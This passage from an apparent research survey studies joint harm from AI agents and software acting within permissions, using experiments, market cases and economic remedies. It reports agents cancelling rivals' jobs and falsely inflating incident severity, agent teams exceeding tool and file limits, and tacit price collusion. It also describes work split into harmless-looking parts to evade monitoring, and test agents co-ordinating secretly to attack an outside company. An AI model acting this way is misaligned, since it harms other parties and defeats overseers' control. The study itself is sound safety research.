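| Reward | Action on the other's jobs | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
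| Own score | Listed, payoff not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The numbers are episodes with at least one crossing, out of 52 in each condition. No agent crossed when the list left the action out, although the agents still had the tool to do so. The competitive reward alone had a statistically clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5, whereas stating the payoff increased crossings for all three models. In 347 of 396 crossings, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the other agent in its written reasoning.

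Kanchi concludes that how the software presents an action matters more than whether it permits the action. However, a menu that lists "cancel the other's job" and states the benefit arguably comes close to suggesting it, and an agent might take the menu as permission that overrides its assignment. The zeros should also be read with some caution, because GLM-5 returned empty text in about a third of its calls in two of the conditions where the action was unlisted. In an earlier test in a second environment, it also crossed in one of ten episodes without any listing.

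Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed a boundary in 100 episodes, though 20 of those episodes offered little temptation because they did not list the action. The most direct comparison comes from the version of the second environment that listed the action with its effect. The two newer models each crossed in 0 of 10 episodes there, while Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10. The difference is large, but 0 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 per cent. When the newer models explained why they declined, they mostly mentioned harm or fairness, and much less often that the job belonged to another agent. An agent that respects boundaries for these reasons might still cross one if it saw no harm in doing so.

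### What survives when software enforces the assignment

Kanchi tested two defences in the second environment, the incident queue where agents compete for an escalation slot. The defences were a second model acting as judge and a reference monitor that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent. Both incidents can meet their deadlines if the agents take turns properly. Each model ran 40 episodes with each defence and 40 with no defence.

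| Model | No defence | Reference monitor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 crossings, 0 missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 crossings, 15 missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 crossings, 14 missed deadlines | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The monitor stopped all crossings by construction. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, because the agents could still have delayed each other in other ways. With the monitor, both agents finished in all 40 episodes for every model, compared with 16 for Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for DeepSeek without a defence. So permitting each agent to do only what its assignment covers prevented nearly all the harm here.

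The remaining harm came from agents overstating the severity of their own incidents to take the slot. Kanchi gave every incident a correct severity level, so a higher rating counts as a false report. Kanchi lists five such reports in the 240 episodes with a defence, with at least one from each model. In one case, the judge blocked the crossing, but an agent based on Sonnet 4.5 still displaced the other agent, which then missed its deadline.

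Both defences missed these reports because they checked only whose incident an action named, although a judge could in principle assess the action's consequences. In a small demonstration, the judge blocked an action for naming the other agent's incident, even though the action would have helped that agent.

One missed deadline in 240 episodes is not many, but the schedule was generous. Each incident could finish with two rounds to spare, so an agent that lost the slot for a while could usually recover. On a tighter schedule, the same false rating might cause missed deadlines much more often, though Kanchi did not test this.

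Catching false ratings is also harder in practice than in a simulation, where the designer sets the correct rating. In a real queue, the agent working on an incident may know more about it than anyone else, but may also overrate it by honest mistake. If both agents exaggerate, neither gains an unfair advantage, but the ratings no longer show which incident is more urgent. Stricter permissions would help only if they took away the agents' right to rate, and then someone else would have to do the rating.

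These experiments used only two agents at a time. A software fault deleted the partial logs of 50 crashed Sonnet 4.5 episodes, which may have slightly lowered the count of crossings without a defence.

### Approval, request and action

A false severity rating takes effect without anyone's approval, but *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies false claims that need approval to take effect. In its example, a message falsely claims that a $100 expense has approval. One agent may deliver the message, other people or programs may hold the right to sign the approval, and a third party may be able to ask the payment tool for the money. The tool checks the signatures before it pays.

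Suppose the policy accepts any two of three signers. The researchers define an action's authority cut as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the collection of signer groups that can authorise action x, then

$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

The cut is two for a two-of-three rule and one when a single signature is enough, assuming that the signers hold separate credentials and that honest signers don't endorse false claims.

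In one experiment with 48 tasks, the agent received a claim whose proof was invalid. When the claim was false, Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1 per cent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The agents had no permission to take this action, and the tool carried out none of the requests because it rejects every invalid proof. Measuring only completed actions would make all four models look equally safe, although two of them depended entirely on the tool to block the action.

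The tool does not provide this protection if enough signers are compromised. In a test with 80 tasks, Llama carried out none of the false actions when the attacker controlled too few signers to produce a valid proof, and all of them when it controlled enough. The payment tool worked as designed, because a valid proof establishes only that the right people signed, not that what they signed is true. No other model passed the behavioural checks for this test, so the result is weak evidence of how other models would respond.

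Zhu and colleagues also found that an authenticated approval made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The effect was about as large when the claim was true. The agents saw the same text in both cases, so they could not tell whether the claim was true.

The route a message took had little effect if its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons reached the researchers' 10-percentage-point threshold for a large effect. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the route sometimes mattered a lot. Under one signing policy, switching routes lowered the rate of false actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 6.7 points for Llama.

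### Teams that overstep their limits

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents keep to their limits over an entire run. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and passes messages between agents. The researchers tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. They recorded every tool call, file access and message, because an agent can give a correct final answer after opening files it should have left alone.

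They scored adherence from 0 to 1, with serious violations counting for more.

| Limit | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools to use | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Which files and records to open | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| What to tell other agents | Not applicable | 0.58 |
| Which agents to contact | Not applicable | 0.84 |

Teams were worse than single agents at staying within their limits. Agents in teams mostly contacted the right agents but shared too much information with them. In every combination, on average, more than half of the agents in a task committed at least one violation.

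In these violations, the agents went beyond what the rules permitted or the task required. Any guarantee of this type assumes that agents stay within their limits, and the violations count against that assumption. They are not evidence that permitted actions combine badly. But the agents could not see the scoring rules during the run, so a violation may mean that an agent ignored a limit it knew about or that it failed to guess one.

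The agents that finished the most work were often the least careful. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness scored 0.82 for completing tasks and 0.43 for adherence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Liu and colleagues combine these and other measures into an overall score, which was highest for Gemini at 0.41. Their text gives the best score as 0.32, but their results table lists 0.41, which matches their formula.

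### Dividing a harmful request

Dividing up a task can also help a malicious user. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams in which a planner divides the work among specialists. A specialist told only to click a button or fill in a form may not detect the harmful purpose. Each step uses a tool that the specialist is supposed to use, so a permissions table would allow every step.

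When a single agent based on GPT-4o controlled a web browser, it completed 10 per cent of the harmful requests. A team with two specialists completed 38 per cent. The effect also depended on how the agents communicated:

| Communication | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Star: everything goes through one coordinator | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain: each agent passes work to the next | 16% | 42.5% |
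| Mesh: all agents write to each other | 7% | 20.6% |

The browser figure may be low in the mesh because every agent sees the whole request and can refuse it. But the star, where agents see less, did slightly better than the mesh on coding tasks, and the researchers say they can't fully explain these reversals. They also found that success on legitimate browser tasks stayed between 81 and 98 per cent while the rate of completed harmful requests varied from 3 to 38 per cent, so they couldn't infer from a team's ordinary performance how easily someone could misuse it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, likewise notes that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, protocols and roles.

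The choice of model had at least as much influence. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3 per cent of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding requests. Splitting the work between two specialists raised Qwen3-VL's completion rate for harmful browser requests from 9 to 40 per cent. Hagag and colleagues tested no monitors or other dedicated safeguards. They also considered only malicious users, so their results do not measure how often a team would cause harm while carrying out legitimate tasks.

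### Prices above the competitive level

Pricing agents can harm people outside the team without any secret, false report or malicious user. Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each has an agent that may set any price it likes. Their weekly profits, with shop A's first, are as follows:

| | B charges the low price | B charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the low price | 60, 60 | 140, 20 |
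| A charges the high price | 20, 140 | 100, 100 |

If the shops compete for only one week, each earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. The low price is the competitive price, and economists call higher prices supracompetitive. Customers lose the cheaper option only when both shops charge the high price, so the harm comes from the combination of their choices.

When the shops compete every week, each agent can keep its price high for as long as the other does, and return to the low price if the other undercuts it. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to profit a week from now compared with profit today. Keeping the price high is then at least as good as undercutting if

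$$\frac{100}{1-\delta} \geq 140 + \frac{60\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The agents need no message or agreement for this, only a view of each other's past prices.

Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn such behaviour through Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much each action is worth in the long run. The programs consistently reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other temporarily punished it, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

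Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models also reach prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt considerably affected how high the prices went, and avoidance of price wars seems to have contributed. Neves and Bussmann, in Stanford Computational Antitrust, report similar behaviour in simulated markets with two sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms chose quantities of several products instead of prices. Without communicating directly, the firms divided the market, each specialising in different products.

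In all these experiments, the agents stayed within their permissions and the scope of the tasks delegated to them. Each agent's task was to earn a profit, and it chose its own price or quantity. A monitor that checked whether each agent had changed only its own price would detect no violation.

Such prices are less certain to last in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that real firms use different models, prompts and data, whereas most experiments pair identical agents. In its theoretical model, high prices are harder to sustain if the agents differ in patience. In the example with two shops, suppose A's δ is 0.9 and B's is 0.4. A would keep the price high, but B earns more by undercutting, so the high price doesn't last. Differences in information should matter too, since an agent can't respond to a price cut it doesn't see. In the paper's experiments,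 however, a difference in model size alone did not end the collusion.

Another weakness is that most of these markets have only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that economic theory predicts, and laboratory experiments confirm, that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Suppose n firms sell identical goods and share the profit from a high price equally. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one week, after which competition removes all profit. Each firm then keeps its price high only if

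$$\delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Results from two identical agents may therefore exaggerate the danger in a crowded market with many different models, but they are more relevant to a local market where two firms have bought the same pricing software.

### From simulated tasks to frequency in use

How often agents cause a certain harm in practice depends on how often they meet each kind of situation s and on how they behave in it:

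$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_s \Pr(s) \cdot \Pr(\text{harm} \mid s)$$

These experiments estimate the second factor in situations the researchers chose. Sonnet 4.5 crossed in all 52 episodes with a competitive reward, a listed action and a stated payoff. If it behaved the same way in real tasks, it would cross about 100 times in a million tasks if one in 10,000 had all three features, and about 100,000 times if one in ten did. Kanchi has no data on which frequency is closer to the truth.

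Some of the rates are probably too high, because researchers look for situations in which something can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that their constructed fragments measure a mechanism, not how common it is, and Zhu and colleagues say much the same about their synthetic tasks. But simulations can make agents look safer than they are. Kanchi acknowledges that Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Short episodes with two agents also leave out harms that build up over weeks or pass through many agents.

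Zero leaks in 480 trials suggest a leak rate below about 0.6 per cent, but only for cases drawn from the same templates and only if the results are independent. More trials of the same kind would lower that bound, but they would not show how often real teams split a protected record, compete for a slot or price against the same rival every week. Measuring that requires counting such situations in the logs of working systems, including situations in which nothing went wrong.

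## What deployed systems have shown

Without complete logs of that kind, the best evidence from working systems comes from a few cases that researchers, regulators or companies have investigated. These involve petrol stations, landlords and traders that use software, and more recently language-model agents. As with the experiments, a case counts directly against the guarantee only if every participant stayed within its permissions. If a participant broke a rule, compliance might have prevented the harm, so the case is evidence about enforcement instead.

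Whether per-agent permissions guarantee non-interference can depend on whose rules define what is permitted. For example, an exchange's computer may accept an illegal order, and a company may let its agent send a request that the recipient never agreed to receive.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

German petrol stations are the clearest case of harm from permitted actions. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which shares the new prices with apps and websites for drivers. The authorities were worried about high prices and about tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement. But the data also let stations monitor each other's prices. Software that learns from such data and sets prices automatically became widely available in 2017.

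Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, estimated how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. They first had to work out which stations used it, since stations don't publish this. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for the week in which its behaviour changed most abruptly on each of four measures:

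- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to a competitor's price change
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest changes on at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this condition, mostly in the summer of 2017.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises the software affects many stations at once, whatever is happening at any one of them. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but the effect depended on the competition:

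| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two or three | Some of them | No increase |
| Two or three | All of them | Almost 40 per cent higher than where none adopted |

As with the two backups, an official who tested one station's pricing software while its only rival still set prices by hand would have found no effect on margins.

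Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a working-paper version of the study, estimated that when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing programs, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. Stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This behaviour resembles the punishments in the laboratory pricing experiments.

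Stations with no competitors showed no significant increase in margins. Better demand forecasts, which could also raise margins without weakening competition, should have helped those stations too.

The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from stations' behaviour. The 2021 version used three measures, including the average size of price changes, and classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters. Its estimate of the average rise in margins was about 9 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the later version. The average effect therefore seems sensitive to the method, but the estimate for two-station markets where both stations adopted was already 38 per cent in 2021. Both versions also assume that head offices that supported the software did not change their stations' pricing in other ways at the same time.

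Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm. They add that a firm which adopts pricing software on its own would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions. But nobody outside the industry can see which software each station bought. If two rivals used the same supplier, and it combined their confidential data to set both firms' prices, the supplier would be co-ordinating them, and the harm might no longer be a permitted one.

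### Landlords with shared rent software

The United States government accused RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords, of enabling such co-ordination. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said its software let landlords compete less and charge more. The software used sensitive, non-public data that landlords shared with the company. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* also describes features designed to limit rent decreases, and meetings RealPage hosted where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

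RealPage and the Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025. The company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, but it agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) dates the court's approval to May, though its headline calls the approval final and its summary calls it preliminary. Two landlords in the same case also settled. The judge approved Greystar's settlement in March 2026 (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026), and the court had entered LivCor's final judgment by July (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

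The RealPage case is hard to classify. The software allowed each landlord to supply its own data, receive a recommendation and set its own rent. If antitrust law forbade sharing the data, the landlords broke a rule, even though the software was built to let them share it. RealPage's settlement doesn't establish whether the sharing was illegal or how much rents rose, if at all.

The alleged scheme also leaks information, as the calendar assistant did. The rent recommended to a landlord depends on rivals' leases, even if the landlord never sees them. The settlement addresses this by restricting the data RealPage may use. The same restriction would not help with the German petrol stations, because their prices are public by law.

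### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered, with no economic news to explain either move. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the two agencies that regulate American futures and share trading, attributes that day's crash to an unsettled market and one very large order. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that follow an index of 500 large American companies. The program aimed for 9 per cent of trading volume, with no limit on price or time.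 It would therefore sell 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 changed hands and 4,500 when 50,000 did, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

Berman (2010) reported in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that offers to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. They were down to 15,000 at 2:40 and only 1,000 about four minutes later. The price fell by 5 per cent in about five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and the E-Mini began to recover. Berman had worked on the inquiry into the crash as an adviser at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but was giving his own views.

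Individual shares were still falling. Many trading firms pulled back when they reached their own limits on losses, risk or position size. Others stopped because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. These precautions protected each firm separately, but so many firms paused that too few buyers remained, which made the crash worse for everyone. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next, then rose more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Berman was struck that the whole market could not find $25 million to buy them at a 23 per cent discount.

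CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected to the emphasis on the large order. It called the order a legitimate way to protect a $75 billion portfolio. The seller sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising, and made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures don't contradict Berman's account. He thought the order mattered because it set off reactions in other traders' programs, which took a few minutes to spread.

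*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) compared E-Mini trading on 6 May with trading on the three previous days. It found that the most active high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If that is right, any part they played in the crash came from trading as they had on days without one. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers another partial explanation. Traders normally keep prices in different markets close together by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. The paper presents suggestive evidence that this broke down, which would have left the large seller dependent on the buyers in a single market.

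One trader was breaking the law on the day of the crash, so the harm may not have come from permitted actions alone. Navinder Sarao practised spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to charges that he had contributed to the crash, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

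Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubted that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They examined millisecond-level records of all E-Mini orders, including those that never led to a trade. Sarao's sell orders were at prices well away from the current price, and an excess of such distant orders had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that the large sale and the state of the market were enough to explain the crash, but conceded that they couldn't rule out a program that watched distant orders and reacted to them. If their explanation is right, lawful trades and prudent pauses in trading would have caused the crash without Sarao.

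### Incidents with language-model agents

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for espionage. As Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), the group had Claude divide the work into parts that looked harmless, which other copies of Claude then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the parts together amounted to espionage.

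In this case, each task on its own looked like work that Claude was allowed to do. But the people in charge were breaking the law, and the organisations they spied on had given nobody permission to enter their systems. The incident confirms outside the laboratory what Hagag and colleagues found when they divided harmful browser tasks among agents. It is not evidence that honest users with permitted tasks would cause similar harm by accident.

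In a second prominent incident, in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their computer security skills and were supposed to work in isolation from each other. Anderson recounts that OpenAI researchers revealed in an August talk that the agents had co-ordinated through a hidden message board and begun to call themselves a "swarm". Some agents shared techniques that others then used, and at least one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

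The agents' assignment did not include attacking an outside company, so they exceeded their delegated scope, and the incident is not a case of harm from permitted actions. The designers had wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated, overlooking their ability to send messages to each other.

The size of the damage depends heavily on whether the agents are isolated from one another. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. If they are isolated, the expected number of escapes is one. But if the first agent to escape can tell the others how it did so, hundreds may follow.

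Anderson uses both incidents to argue that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. The Hugging Face attack supports this less well than the espionage campaign does. He acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so many of those that joined may have been misbehaving beforehand. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse such work. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often agents with the usual safeguards would do the same.

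In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported another failure of isolation, this time in its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Copies of the model had used public websites to co-ordinate with agents in other test runs, and the model had tried to attack a real software project. Anderson considers the co-ordination less serious than in the OpenAI case.

### What the records leave out

People investigate the incidents they notice, so a list of incidents cannot show how often permitted actions cause harm. A stock-market crash or a break-in at a company is hard to miss, but a driver who pays €2 more for a tank of petrol has no reason to suspect the software, and no station's conduct looks unusual. Assad and colleagues could find this harm because Germany's records cover every station, including those that never adopted the software and those that adopted it with no effect on margins. A comparable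 study of language-model agents would need records of ordinary runs as well as incidents.

It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. The petrol study could compare many local markets, but the crash of 6 May 2010 was a single event. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can repeat it, because analysts don't have the specifications of the trading programs active that day. They compared it instead with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path in the same hour of both afternoons, apart from the sudden fall and rebound in 2010. Heavy traffic in a nervous market was therefore not enough to cause a crash, but one comparison can't establish which of the other differences mattered. Nobody has shown what OpenAI's agents would have done without the message board, either. In an experiment by Anthropic,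 co-operating agents found about as many security flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson suspects that co-operation helps more in real attacks, where speed matters.

Joint harm can be hard to see in ordinary logs, even when they are accurate. If agents A and B each delete a backup, each agent's log records one authorised deletion, and an auditor who reads only one log finds nothing wrong. An auditor who reads both still needs to know that the two files were the only copies of the same database to recognise the harm.

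The SEC had this difficulty on a much larger scale. E-Minis trade on a single exchange, so investigators assembled those records in a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and conventions, and a dedicated team needed about three months to put the records into one database. Even then, investigators mostly worked with minute-by-minute totals, although many firms trade within thousandths of a second.

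Part of the crash left no trace in the trading records, because a firm that decides not to buy makes no trade. More than 20 SEC staff spent the summer interviewing trading firms to find out why they had withdrawn. The staff had expected to hear mostly about differences between the exchanges' rules, but the firms talked about their own limits and their doubts about the data. Investigators of language-model agents can read the reasoning that the agents wrote down at the time, but it does not always explain why they acted as they did. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents wrote about other agents' participation, but Anderson considers it unclear how strongly they influenced one another.

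## Managing the harm that permitted actions cause together

People can often prevent a joint harm without knowing how much each party contributed to it. A city can protect the fish in its river if it tracks the total amount of pollutant, but a court dividing the damages afterwards has to find out who dumped what. Remedies for joint harm differ mainly in what information they require and who is in a position to use them.

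### Prices and quotas for the river

Any two limits that add up to 100 grams a day protect the fish, but some pairs are worth more to the factories than others. Suppose one more gram is worth 100 − x dollars to the large factory when it already dumps x grams a day, and 60 − y dollars to the small factory when it dumps y. Economists call these amounts marginal benefits. Added up over all the grams, they give a daily benefit of

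$$\left(100x - \frac{x^2}{2}\right) + \left(60y - \frac{y^2}{2}\right)$$

Without any rule, each factory dumps until another gram is worth nothing to it. That means 100 grams from the large factory and 60 from the small one, which kills the fish. The city can bring the total down to 100 in several ways, all of which require a meter at each factory:

| Rule | Large factory | Small factory | Daily benefit | What else the city must know |
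|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits of 40 and 60 | 40 g | 60 g | $5,000 | The safe total |
| Fixed limits of 50 and 50 | 50 g | 50 g | $5,500 | The safe total |
| Tradable limits | 70 g | 30 g | $5,900 | The safe total and who has sold what |
| A charge of $30 per gram | 70 g | 30 g | $5,900 | The safe total and how the factories will respond |

With limits of 50 each, another gram is worth $50 to the large factory but only $10 to the small one, so moving a gram of allowance to the large factory adds about $40. Such moves keep adding value until another gram is worth the same to both:

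$$100 - x = 60 - y \quad \text{and} \quad x + y = 100$$

The solution is x = 70 and y = 30, where another gram is worth $30 to either factory.

A city that knew both factories' benefits could set limits of 70 and 30 grams. Without that knowledge, it can reach the same amounts by letting the factories trade their limits. If the limits start at 40 and 60 grams and the price is $30 per gram, the small factory sells 30 grams of its allowance for $900, and each factory ends up $450 better off. The limits still add up to 100 grams after every trade, so the product condition still holds and neither factory has to watch what the other dumps.

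The charge goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state can correct an externality by making people pay for the harm their actions do to others. At $30 a gram, the large factory stops at 70 grams and the small one at 30, because another gram would cost more than it is worth to them. The city collects $3,000 a day, which the factories would keep if the city gave them tradable limits for free instead.

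A charge is riskier than tradable limits if the city misjudges how much dumping is worth to the factories. Suppose another gram is really worth 120 − x dollars to the large factory. At a charge of $30 per gram, it then dumps 90 grams, the total reaches 120 and the fish die. With tradable limits, the total stays at 100 and the mistake only raises the price to $40. The large factory then dumps 80 grams and the small one 20.

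The river's abrupt threshold makes this risk worse. Pigou's charge equals the harm that one more gram does, but here a gram does no harm until the total reaches 100, and the next one kills the fish. The $30 charge is therefore just a way to reach a chosen total, and a $29 charge would lead to 102 grams. The city could leave a margin by charging $35, which lowers the total to 90 grams and the benefit to $5,575. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares charges with quotas for a regulator who is unsure of the costs and benefits. Roughly, a quota is better when the harm from each extra unit rises quickly, and a charge is better when that harm stays about the same.

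Both methods suit countable resources, such as grams of material, machine hours or server requests. They are much less useful for leaks, because people can't measure how much of a secret has been revealed or pay to make it secret again.

### Bargaining and compensation

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected that a charge isn't always necessary. He pointed out that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the fish harms the factories. If everyone's rights are clear and enforceable and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on whatever is worth most to them in total, regardless of who holds the rights at the start.

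Cutting the total from 160 grams to 100 costs the factories $900 a day. Suppose the anglers who use the river value the fish at $2,000 a day. If the factories have a right to dump, the anglers can pay them between $900 and $2,000 a day to stop at 100. If the anglers have a right to a living river, the factories would pay at most $900 a day for it, so the anglers would refuse. The fish survive in both cases, although the anglers are richer in the second. But if the anglers valued the fish at only $500 a day, the fish would die in both cases. Anyone who thinks the fish matter for other reasons needs a rule that doesn't depend on what anglers will pay.

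Coase knew that bargaining is usually costly, so it matters in practice who the law gives the right to. If 1,000 anglers value the fish at $2 each, each may hope that the others will pay. If the factories instead need permission from all 1,000, and each angler has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is only about 37 per cent.

Two parties can also fail to agree if each hides what the deal is worth to them. The small factory loses $450 by cutting back from 60 grams to 30, and the large one gains $1,350 by going from 40 to 70, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both. But the small factory may claim to need $1,500 and lose the deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and a trade may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee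 that every worthwhile trade happens.

Bargaining also requires a different kind of permission list. Sudhir (2021), in *A mathematical definition of property rights in a Debreu economy*, defines a rights structure as a list of the actions that each agent may forbid each other agent from taking. An agent can then consent to an action it could have forbidden. Sudhir notes that an observer can't infer such a list from behaviour without assuming that people respect each other's rights. A log of software agents' actions therefore can't replace a record of who was entitled to object to those actions.

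Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three ways to protect a right once the law has assigned it. Suppose agent A holds the noon slot on the test server:

| Protection | What agent B may do | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Take the slot if A agrees | A and B |
| Liability rule | Take it without asking and pay compensation | A court or the platform |
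| Inalienability | Nothing, even if A wants to sell | Nobody |

A property rule requires B to get A's consent before taking the slot, so nobody else needs to know what the slot is worth to A. A liability rule lets B take the slot and compensate A, so the platform has to estimate that value. If it sets compensation too low, B will take slots that A needed more. But a liability rule still works when B has no time to negotiate or can't tell in advance whom an accident will affect. Compensation deters a software agent's owner only if the owner pays it.

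Inalienability is useful when a bargain would harm people who have no part in it. The two teams with the shared database might agree to delete both backups and split the savings, although their customers rely on the data. A rule that nobody may delete the last backup prevents this even if both teams want to do it. But the rule also makes them keep paying to store a backup when nobody needs the database any more.

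### Liability for a shared harm

When several people cause one harm that can't be divided between them, joint and several liability makes each of them owe the victim the full amount. The victim may not collect it more than once, and whoever pays can usually claim a share from the others. If two factories owe a fishery $1,500 and one is bankrupt, the fishery can collect the full $1,500 from the other. Under purely several liability, it could collect only the solvent factory's share.

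The victim therefore doesn't have to prove how much each factory contributed, which helps greatly when records are poor. But a firm that contributed little may have to pay everyone's share, and many American states have restricted the rule for this reason.

Joint liability also requires an existing liability to divide. If both factories kept to their permits and took reasonable care, the fishery may have no claim against either. A permit doesn't always protect its holder from being sued, but the law has to impose strict liability, which applies without fault, to reliably cover harm from careful, permitted actions.

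Even strict liability may not get the factories to cut back. Suppose they owe $1,500 for each day they kill fish, and each pays half. If they are dumping 70 and 30 grams, neither gains by dumping more, because it would earn at most $450 more and owe $750. But if they are already dumping 100 and 60, neither gains by cutting back alone. To save the fish, either the large factory would have to cut to 40 grams or the small one would have to stop completely. Either change would cost the factory making it $1,800, more than the $750 it would save. Like Whiff and Poof with their buttons, the factories can get stuck in the worse of two stable patterns. Unless each owes more than $1,800, they need an agreement or a limit to get out.

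### Contributions too small to notice

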